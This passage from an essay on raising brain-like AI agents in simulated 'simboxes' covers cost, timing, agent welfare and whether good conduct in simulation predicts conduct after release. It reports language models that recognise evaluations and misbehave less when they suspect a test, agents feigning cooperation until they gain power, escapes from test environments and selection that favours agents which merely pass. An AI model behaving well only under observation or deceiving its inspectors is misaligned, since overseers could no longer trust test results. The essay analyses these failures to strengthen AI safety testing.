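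Cotra thought that even 10^27 was too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because such a low figure would have given some existing game-playing systems a substantial chance of transforming the world, which they hadn't done. Her median estimate, assuming the algorithms of 2020, was about 10^28 operations, or $14 billion at the H100 price. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two or three years, which would lower the price to between $1.7 billion and $3.5 billion by 2026. A programme of 750 runs would still cost more than a trillion dollars.

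She also gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Most of the weight went to methods that assume a system learns less efficiently than a person, as current neural networks do. The cheapest of these methods centred on about 10^32 operations, which would cost $140 trillion. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that her emphasis on computing power has held up well since 2020, although her overall forecast has not. Affordable reruns need agents that learn at close to human efficiency, which she considered an unlikely route to advanced AI, although her low weight on the lifetime anchor is not evidence that brain-like agents are impossible.

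### What testing adds to the bill

Developers of any new kind of agent make many exploratory runs before they have one worth releasing. Cannell argues that if they need N runs anyway, they can do all of them in simboxes and then raise one more agent in the real world with the finished design. Testing would increase the number of runs from N to N + 1. For a project with 20 runs, that's an extra 5%. He thinks simulating the world would take little compute compared with running the agents in it.

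A reader objected that a safe design would take many runs in many different worlds, each with its own population and books. Cannell answered that research is already moving through a series of simulated worlds, from Atari games to Minecraft, so most of those runs would happen with or without a simbox. He thought a simbox would cost much more only if agents learned less well in an ancient or magical world than in a modern one, which he doubted because human brains have hardly changed in the past few thousand years.

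This is a reasonable answer about the cost of keeping agents in a closed world, but it treats N as given. Developers who only want a capable agent might stop after 20 runs, because they can see fairly quickly whether an agent is capable. Finding out how often its drives produce a bad adult would take far more runs. If safety required the 750-run programme and one final run in the real world, developers would need 731 extra runs, which would cost about $960 million at the middle estimate. Testing all 59,049 combinations of drive strengths described earlier, with five agents for each, would cost nearly $390 billion.

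Whether $1 billion is a lot depends on how many agents the developers want to sell. They can copy a trained adult agent and spread the cost of its upbringing across all the copies. A billion-dollar programme that produced a million working copies would add $1,000 to the price of each.

Current training costs are less encouraging. Byrnes estimates that training GPT-4, a language model from 2023, cost $40 million. At that price, 750 runs would cost $30 billion. If a brain-like agent cost as much to train as the largest systems of its day, developers might be able to afford only a few full-sized reruns and have to answer their remaining questions with smaller agents.

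### A restart that OpenAI measured

OpenAI once restarted a large training run from scratch and published the amount of computing it used. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that learned to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. After ten months of training, the agent beat the world champions in April 2019.

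During those months, the game's publisher released new versions, and the researchers kept changing their own code. Starting again each time was impractical, so roughly every two weeks they altered the existing network to fit the new conditions while keeping its skill, then let it continue learning. They called this surgery and did it more than twenty times.

In May 2019, the researchers began training a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game, the network and the settings. Training took two months and used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, roughly a fifth of the 770 or so used for the original agent. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the original and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it.

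Rerun's total comes to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, slightly more than the smallest total for a childhood in the table. At the H100 price, that would cost about $18,000. But the published totals cover only the computing that updated the network and leave out the machines that played the games.

Running the games took a lot of computing in itself. The researchers gave OpenAI Five lists of numbers describing the game, partly because rendering every frame would have multiplied the project's computing many times over. This is some evidence against Cannell's view that simulating a world takes little computing compared with running the agents in it. A brain-sized agent would be much larger than OpenAI Five, which had about 159 million adjustable connections, so the world might account for a smaller share of the total. But an agent that grows up among faces and voices needs a world it can see and hear,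 which takes more computing to simulate than one described by lists of numbers.

Rerun took relatively little compute because the researchers already knew what to build. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have started with it, because they needed the ten months of trial and error to arrive at the final design. Developers correcting an agent's drives would similarly have to search for good drives before the last run, which might take a fifth as much compute as the search, or far less.

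Berner and colleagues also estimated how long their project would have taken if they had restarted training after each of twenty major changes. At two months per restart, it would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they say they would probably have made fewer changes. They made one of the changes, a move to a new version of the game, eight days before the match against the champions. If they had restarted then, they would have missed the match. A company with a release date would feel the same pressure to alter the existing agent, even if it suspected that the agent would keep its old values.

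The experiment provides little evidence about values. The researchers had chosen the reward at the start and made only minor adjustments to it, so Rerun did not correct a faulty drive. They also trained Rerun only once, so we can't tell how much a second restart would have differed from the first.

### Elapsed time

Developers can buy more chips to raise many agents at once, but they still have to wait for an agent to grow up before they can inspect it as an adult. At 100 times human speed, thirty years take about 110 days. With 250 chips for each agent, 75 agents would need 18,750 chips, and the agents would all reach adulthood together. Ten such rounds, one after another, would take three years.

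The developers could instead rent 187,500 chips and test all ten sets of drives at once. The bill would be the same, and they would have their answer in 110 days. But they would have to write all ten sets before seeing any adult agents, even though the later sets should correct what went wrong with the earlier ones. Testing the sets one at a time would also require time between rounds to inspect the agents and rewrite the drives. If that took two months each time, the ten rounds would take four and a half years.

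Byrnes estimates that a run would take weeks to months, partly by assuming that agents would read and think faster than people. Cannell thinks existing kinds of chip are unlikely to speed up a single brain-sized agent much, so his plan depends on copies that learn in parallel.

The 110-day figure assumes that a hundred copies of a brain-like agent would learn a hundred times as fast as one, which is unlikely. When Berner and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game, using eight times as much experience per update made early learning only about 2.5 times as fast. If that relationship continued up to a hundred copies, they would learn only about eight times as fast as one, and the childhood would take four years and cost about $17 million. This is a long extrapolation from a video game, and the researchers thought that the benefit of using more experience per update would increase later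 in training.

### Carers and competitors

Human time could cost more than computing. If each agent needs 2,000 hours of conversation with people who earn $50 an hour, that adds $100,000 to each run, or $75 million to the programme. That is much less than the $1 billion for computing, but if the brain needs only 10^13 operations per second, the conversation would cost more than seven times as much as the computing.

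An upbringing more like a human one would be far more expensive. Eight hours of company a day for 18 years comes to 52,560 hours, which would cost $2.6 million per agent, twice the middle estimate for computing. Raising 750 agents this way would take about 20,000 people a full working year. Developers would have a strong incentive to use recorded videos or simulated companions instead, which could fail to provide the responses the drives depend on.

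Delay may be the largest cost. Suppose a company's agent earns $10 million a day. If the company withdraws it for a single 110-day round of retraining, the company gives up $1.1 billion, which is more than the cost of computing for the entire programme. It might also lose customers to a rival that kept its agent working.

The rival's agent could have the same fault. Byrnes argues that an agent with no regard for human welfare might still make its owner a lot of money, as long as cooperating suited it. He compares this to the profits of slave owners whose slaves hated them and were waiting for a chance to revolt. The careful company would see the cost of a rerun in its next accounts, but not the benefit of avoiding a disaster. If the rival's agent caused that disaster instead, the careful company would have paid for a rerun that didn't prevent it.

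### What developers might owe the agents they stop

The estimates so far count the agents only as an expense. If the agents could suffer, or if ending their lives wronged them, there would also be a moral objection to the programme. Its 750 childhoods would contain 22,500 years of experience, and the full search through the combinations of drives would contain nearly nine million years. Many of those agents would have drives that the developers later rejected, and some of those drives might make an agent miserable as well as dangerous.

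Nobody knows whether a brain-like agent would be conscious, but its resemblance to a brain makes the possibility harder to dismiss. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They urged companies to acknowledge the issue and start assessing their systems for signs of either. In 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. A similar promise would protect few of the agents in a retraining programme, since most would never be released.

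Cannell proposes archiving every agent of moral worth, so that someone could revive it once the danger from selfish AI has passed. He also suggests avoiding or faking pain in the simulation where possible. Any agent with preferences will find some situations worse than others, but he thinks human and animal suffering goes beyond this, and that developers might be able to leave out the excess.

Protecting agents from being hurt could conflict with the purpose of their upbringing, because an agent that has never been hurt may have trouble understanding why others mind it. Byrnes has a similar worry about leaving out spite. Archiving an agent would let its life continue later, but it couldn't undo a miserable childhood. If bad childhoods are the main concern, developers should raise fewer agents, but they would then be less sure that the new drives were safe for people. Stopping the unhappy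 agents early would reduce the suffering but would also remove some that might have grown into good adults.

Storing the agents would be cheap. Cannell put the price of keeping 10 terabytes in the slowest kind of cloud storage at about $100 a year, so storing all 750 would cost $75,000 a year. Reviving them would be far more expensive. Each agent has its own connections, so they couldn't share memory as copies do. At 125 chips each, running all 750 would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

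Cannell expects the price to fall eventually to about $10 a year per agent, the cost of electricity for hardware as efficient as a brain. The archived agents would have to wait until somebody builds such hardware. The developers would also have to protect the archive from theft, because it would contain working copies of every agent the programme had produced that hoarded or lied.

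## Whether conduct in simulation predicts conduct after release

Suppose that, after their reruns, the developers of the hospital agent have found drives that seem to work. In the walled town, most agents with these drives share their bandages, keep honest counts and look after people who can't repay them. The developers now have to decide whether the same drives are safe in a real hospital.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, compares this kind of decision with car safety in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022). Carmakers crash test cars and then drive them on quiet roads, where a steering fault will probably show up. If they miss one, the worst result is usually a few accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety worked this way but thinks good test results could easily mislead. Wentworth makes the related argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022)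 that people are good at improving designs by trial and error, provided they can see what went wrong.

An agent's conduct in a simbox might not predict its conduct after release, for four reasons. The agent might suspect a test, release might give it powers it never had in the simulation, its values might change afterwards, or repeated selection might favour agents that merely do well on the test.

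### Agents that suspect a test

Karnofsky illustrates the first danger with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while many of his rivals failed drug tests. Investigators later concluded that he had doped throughout his career and hidden it skillfully. If developers catch an agent deceiving people, change its training and then catch it less often, they can't tell from that improvement alone whether the agent has become more honest, a better liar, or better at judging when it would get caught.

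Cannell first replies that his agents know nothing about computers or the judges' scores, so they can't suspect a test or practise pleasing the judges. He argues that this ignorance, together with access to the agents' thoughts, prevents most of the deception other writers expect.

An agent that doesn't know it is in a simulation could still deceive its neighbours. It might steal bandages at night and hide the theft from the healer. But the developers can watch it when it believes it is alone, which no anti-doping agency could do with Lance Armstrong, so they will find out if it is honest only when others are present.

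One reader told Cannell that an advanced AI could easily guess it was in a simulation. It might notice that its world had far too little computing power to have produced it, and it might even behave well for a very long time, just in case. Cannell again answered that his agents would know too little to guess this, which is more convincing for agents of roughly human ability than for much cleverer ones.

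The agent's ignorance also has to last. *Truth and Advantage* (2023), a response to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, raises the problem that once an AI is deployed, it is likely to learn a truth that developers kept from it in training. Developers could also lose control of the simulation, since current AI agents have already escaped test environments that people believed were closed.

Cannell's second reply is that judges can read an agent's thoughts, though the cost would probably limit them to a sample. Suppose an agent plans something harmful in 5 of its 1,000 important decisions, and the judges read the thoughts behind 200 decisions chosen at random. They will miss all five harmful plans about a third of the time, or about 3% of the time if they read 500. Both figures assume that they recognise a harmful plan when they read one. Karnofsky adds that an AI might arrange its own "digital brain"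 to mislead inspectors, though he thinks this would be quite a bit harder than misbehaving in secret.

### Language models that recognise tests

Today's language models give some idea of what happens when an AI suspects a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that if it compared a random test with a random real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

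Recognising a test matters most if it changes how the model behaves. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good conduct had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

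OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found something similar the same year. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking, and the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that it broke the rules less when it thought it was in one. The improvement may have been partly real and partly an Armstrong effect. By February 2026, Apollo had seen so many such remarks from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's values without substantial further experiments.

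These models learned about AI testing from human writing. An agent raised in the walled town would have read nothing about it, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often Cannell's agents would become suspicious. The percentages are more relevant to the agent that finally works in the hospital, because it has to understand the modern world and may well read about AI tests, including simboxes.

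### Powers the simulation lacked

An agent might cooperate while people can still switch it off, because cooperating suits it, then stop when they no longer can. Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, and Byrnes uses the same name. In Shakespeare's *King Lear*, the king divides his kingdom between two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding, and they treat him with contempt once they have power.

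Karnofsky contrasts this with the Volkswagen scandal. The company programmed engines to run their emission controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Regulators could discover this by testing cars on real roads, but nobody could safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to overpower humanity.

A simbox can show how an agent uses power before it has any real power. If Lear could have given his daughters an imaginary kingdom that they believed was real, he would have learned how they would treat him before giving up his own. Cannell's final test does much the same by giving one agent magical power over all the others. This is perhaps the best argument for a simbox, since an agent that knows about testing could not take part sincerely in such an experiment.

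An agent's power in the real world may still differ from the magical power it had in the simulation. In a footnote to *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell says that an adult agent's abilities depend mainly on its architecture, the computing used for its learning, and the quality and quantity of its training data. The tests improve the architecture but limit the data and, to some extent, the computing. These limits help keep the test agents harmless, but an agent raised on a modern library with more hardware would be more capable than any agent tested. The reader who raised the simulation problem also worried that an agent might behave well only until it reached abilities that the simbox couldn't support.

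According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the core of the pessimists' case is that developers train AI systems in settings where the systems can't cause a disaster, and the systems later become far more intelligent and have many more options. The essay argues that this case is much weaker than its proponents claim.

Cannell proposes measuring altruism in many simulations of increasing complexity and tracking how it changes as agents become more capable. If 80% of agents turned out well at each of ten levels of ability, developers would have some reason to expect a similar result at the eleventh. A steadily falling share would be a warning. But the trend can't reveal a problem that appears only above the levels tested. Karnofsky compares research on today's AI systems to studying human medicine using only mice, because most of these systems can't yet deceive people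 in the ways that worry him. He compares preparing for systems far beyond human ability to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials.

The judges may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works and he shares the plans online, but he never thinks to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Judges might similarly score an agent's generosity in hundreds of dilemmas but never test what it does when its own copies disagree with it.

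### Testing a design instead of an individual

Cannell's third reply is that critics misunderstand what he wants to release. He wants to release a new agent raised with the tested design, not the town's best agent. He compares the design with the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. Researchers used the same architecture for text, video, music and Go, so nobody would reject it for news articles just because it first succeeded on Wikipedia.

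Retraining from scratch solves part of the problem, because the hospital agent won't inherit any strange local habit that the best agent in the simulated town picked up. But the hospital agent needs a modern upbringing, so in the formula V = f(drives, upbringing, seed), where V is the agent's values, only the drives and f stay the same. The developers have used ancient or magical worlds to test how f turns these drives into values, while the released agent is a new run under new conditions.

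The comparison with transformers also suits skills better than values. A transformer trained on music learns quite different things from one trained on Wikipedia, though both are able to learn. The developers of the hospital agent need two different upbringings to produce the same dependable concern for people. Researchers could also try a transformer on music and lose only time and money if it failed, whereas if the agent's concern for people failed in the modern world, its developers might not find out until it had hurt someone.

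Cannell expects conduct in simulation to carry over after release because he thinks intelligence and altruism don't depend on the details of a world. His agents would learn to recognise other agents of any kind and help them achieve what they want. Developers could test this with many kinds of simulated people and situations, enough to cover what is likely in the near future.

In an exchange with Cannell, Byrnes asked whether the simbox would contain real people. If it didn't, people would be new to the released agent. He also doubted that recognising other agents was as simple as Cannell suggested. Even a simple animatronic robot gives him a strong impression of being alive, and he thinks an AI that worked to empower such robots would be doing the wrong thing. An agent from a walled town would not have met the talking lifts and breathing training dummies found in a hospital.

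Another reader objected that a sound design could still fail if developers made a mistake the first time they used it outside the simulation. Cannell answered that they would mostly be running exactly the same code as in the simulation. This would rule out many mistakes, but developers would still have to change any part that depended on the simulation, such as a detector for cartoon faces.

*The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Jiang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of simulator used in reinforcement learning. Some are "digital twins", accurate enough to train the controller that will run the real system. Others are rough models that developers use only to check a method, after which they discard the trained controller and apply the method again to real data. Jiang says that failure in a rough model can rule out hopeless methods, but success there doesn't guarantee success in reality. Cannell's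 simbox is a rough model in this sense, so its results should give developers more confidence in rejecting drives than in accepting them.

Jiang also says that a rough model should reproduce the limits developers will face in the real system. Developers could therefore rehearse the move to a new world by choosing drives in ten simulated worlds, then raising agents with those drives in an eleventh that has unfamiliar ideas and inventions. If the share of good agents fell from 80% to 50%, the drop would give a first estimate of how much a change of world affects conduct.

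However, the developers couldn't rehearse the whole move out of simulation, because an agent raised with computers and AI tests would lack the ignorance on which Cannell's first reply depends. They can't easily test an agent that knows the modern world but doesn't suspect a test, though they can test agents that meet only one of those conditions.

### What robots show about leaving a simulation

Robotics researchers have measured how well skills learned in simulation work outside it. In 2018, an OpenAI team trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a block in a robotic hand. The median run reached 50 successful turns in a row in simulation, the most the researchers counted, and 13 on the real hand.

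The team had varied the simulated friction, weights and other conditions during training. Without this variation, the median on the real hand was 0. Developers would have a similar reason to raise agents in many different worlds, even if a single world gave better scores.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian and colleagues (2020) compared several programs for steering a robot through rooms and checked whether those that did best in simulation also did best on a real robot. This is closer to what the developers of the hospital agent need to know. With the simulator's usual settings, the correlation between success rates in simulation and in reality was only 0.18. The simulated robots had learned to slide along walls and take shortcuts that didn't exist in reality. After the researchers adjusted the settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

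A simulation can therefore rank designs well, but these researchers needed results from real robots to find out which settings worked. The developers of the first brain-like agent would have no such results from earlier releases. Robots are also an easier case because they don't conceal how they would behave, as a brain-like agent might. The experiments measured whether skill carries over from simulation, which is very little evidence about whether kindness would.

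### Values that change after release

Even a correct verdict on an adult agent can go out of date, because a brain-like agent never stops learning. The hospital agent might deceive no one during the test and be honest on its first day, but later discover that nobody checks the counts on Sundays, or read an argument that changes its view of what patients are owed.

Wentworth's example of a slow fault is leaded petrol. It made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests couldn't reveal that it would make people less intelligent and more aggressive. Detecting those effects required exposing a large population for decades, which happened when companies sold the fuel to the public.

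Simulated time can run much faster than real time, so the developers could continue the test after the agents grew up. Suppose they watched 75 good adults for ten more simulated years, which would take about five weeks at a hundred times human speed, and none turned bad. By the earlier 3/n rule, 750 agent-years without a failure would still leave yearly failure rates of up to 0.4% plausible. At the top of that range, about four of a thousand working copies would turn bad in the first year.

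The estimate also assumes that life in the simulation would change the agents as much as life outside would. An adult in the walled town may go for years without meeting a new idea, while the hospital agent could read about a thousand in a morning. Ten years without trouble in the town would therefore be weak evidence of how the agent would behave after reading them.

An agent's conduct could also improve after release. If Byrnes's starting suggestion is right and an agent's eventual values depend mainly on its drives and the real world, good drives might correct some of the effects of a poor upbringing. Developers might then reject drives that would eventually have produced good agents. But the possibility of improvement would reassure them only if they had other evidence that the drives were good and the agent did no lasting damage in the meantime. They could keep inspecting the working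 copies, but by then the agents would know why they were being inspected, and a fault might appear too late for a rerun.

### Running again until an agent passes

The remaining danger comes from the developers' own choices. Suppose 30% of the runs with a certain set of drives produce a good adult, and that 95% of good agents and 20% of bad ones pass the final test. The developers delete any agent that fails, start again with a new random seed, and release the first one that passes.

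In 1,000 such runs, 285 of the 300 good agents would pass, along with 140 of the 700 bad ones. Of the 425 that passed, 140 would be bad, which is 33%. The same calculation in odds is

odds of good to bad after a pass = (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.95 / 0.20) ≈ 2

As in the earlier example of picking out good adults, raising more agents doesn't improve these odds, so a third of releases will be bad however many retries the developers allow. Extra retries only make it more likely that they release an agent, whether good or bad. With one attempt, the chance that an agent passes is 42.5%, and the chance that the developers release a bad one is 14%. With five attempts, these chances rise to 94% and 31%.

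| Good runs | Bad agents that pass | Released agents that are bad | Average runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 33% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 5% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 30% | 2% | 4.7% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 20% | 5.0% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.3 |

The table assumes that 95% of good agents pass the test. Better drives that make 80% of runs good cut the share of bad releases from 33% to 5%, even with the original test. To get the same result with the original drives, the developers would need a test that passed about one bad agent in fifty instead of one in five. Passing more of the good agents would hardly help, since 32% of releases would still be bad even if every good agent passed.

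The developers also need to know how many bad agents the test misses, and they can't work that out from a high pass rate alone. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a 97% pass rate on a test that catches 60% of faults, compared with the same rate on one that catches 99%. Suppose the 3% of agents that fail are all bad. With the first test, another 2% of all the agents are bad but passed. With the second, only about 0.03% are.

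Developers could check how well the simulation test catches bad agents by raising some that are known to be bad and counting how many pass. Karnofsky supports a version of this idea for language models, in which researchers deliberately train a model to deceive so that they can study it. Developers of brain-like agents would already have suitable drives, such as drives A, which they rejected because they led to hoarding. But this would only show how well the test catches faults that the developers know how to produce.

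### Selecting agents and shaping them

Starting again when an agent fails a test is safer than training it until it passes. Matt MacDermott (2025) illustrates this in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* with an example in which 10% of training ideas produce a good AI, and a test correctly identifies 90% of good systems and 90% of bad ones. If developers discard every failure and try another idea at random, half the systems that pass will be good. If they instead train each system until it passes, he thinks the share will probably stay near 10%, because the bad ones will learn to pass without becoming good.

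He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence into French and gives the money to the first person who can, who does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

Cannell's agents never learn their scores, so they are like Alice's strangers. But an outer-loop search uses the scores to choose the next drives, which gives the search a little of what Bob's poster gave the passer-by. MacDermott accepts that developers normally use past results this way. He thinks it causes far less trouble than training on the test, though it can still produce systems that fit the test too closely.

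Wentworth is more worried about this. He imagines a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on his screen. They fix some faults but also write programs that fail silently. Rewarding low numbers favours hidden faults even if nobody intends it. If the hospital agent's developers kept changing the drives until their judges saw no more hoarding, they might end up with agents that hoarded where the judges never looked.

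The search could still be worthwhile. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers have to consider the share of good runs and the quality of the test together. Suppose the search raises the share of good runs from 30% to 80%, but the test misses 60% of bad agents instead of 20%. The share of released agents that are bad then falls from 33% to 14%. If the search had weakened the test without improving the drives, 60% of released agents would be bad.

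The reply also suggests using spare runs to find out which training ideas are bad and dropping those ideas, which does more good than discarding failures one at a time. Developers could also test agents early, since some tests that work on children fail with adults who have learned to get round them. They would have good reason to keep one test in reserve and never use its results to choose drives.

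### When the same mistake affects every run

All these figures assume that the test's errors are independent from one agent to the next. A second test with the same error rates would cut the share of released agents that are bad from 33% to 9% if its errors were also independent of the first test's. If it missed the same bad agents as the first, the share would stay at about a third.

A test can also have a blind spot that affects every run with the same drives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test can't detect the particular fault these drives cause. If it can't, every bad agent passes and 71% of releases are bad; otherwise, no bad agent passes. Developers who keep trying until an agent passes therefore have a 14% chance overall of releasing a bad one. This is lower than 33%, but if the test does have the blind spot, any bad agents from further reruns will pass too.

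The outcomes of the runs may also be linked. A reader commenting on MacDermott's essay pointed out that many approaches may work if good values are easy to produce, and perhaps none will if they are hard to produce. In the extreme case, there is a 30% chance that the drives make every agent good and a 70% chance that they make every agent bad. If the first agent passes the original test, there is a 33% chance that it is bad. If the first fails and the second passes, there is an 89% chance that the second is bad. Developers who kept trying until an agent passed would release a bad one 70% of the time, the same as if they had not tested. They would do better to treat each failure as evidence against the drives and stop after one or two failures.

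An unbroken series of passes can be just as hard to interpret. With the original 30% of good runs, a test that couldn't detect the fault would pass 98.5% of agents, while one that could would pass only 28.5%. To anyone who knew the 30% figure, five passes in a row would strongly suggest that the test couldn't detect the fault. But the developers wouldn't know it, and they could easily take the same passes as proof that they had found excellent drives.
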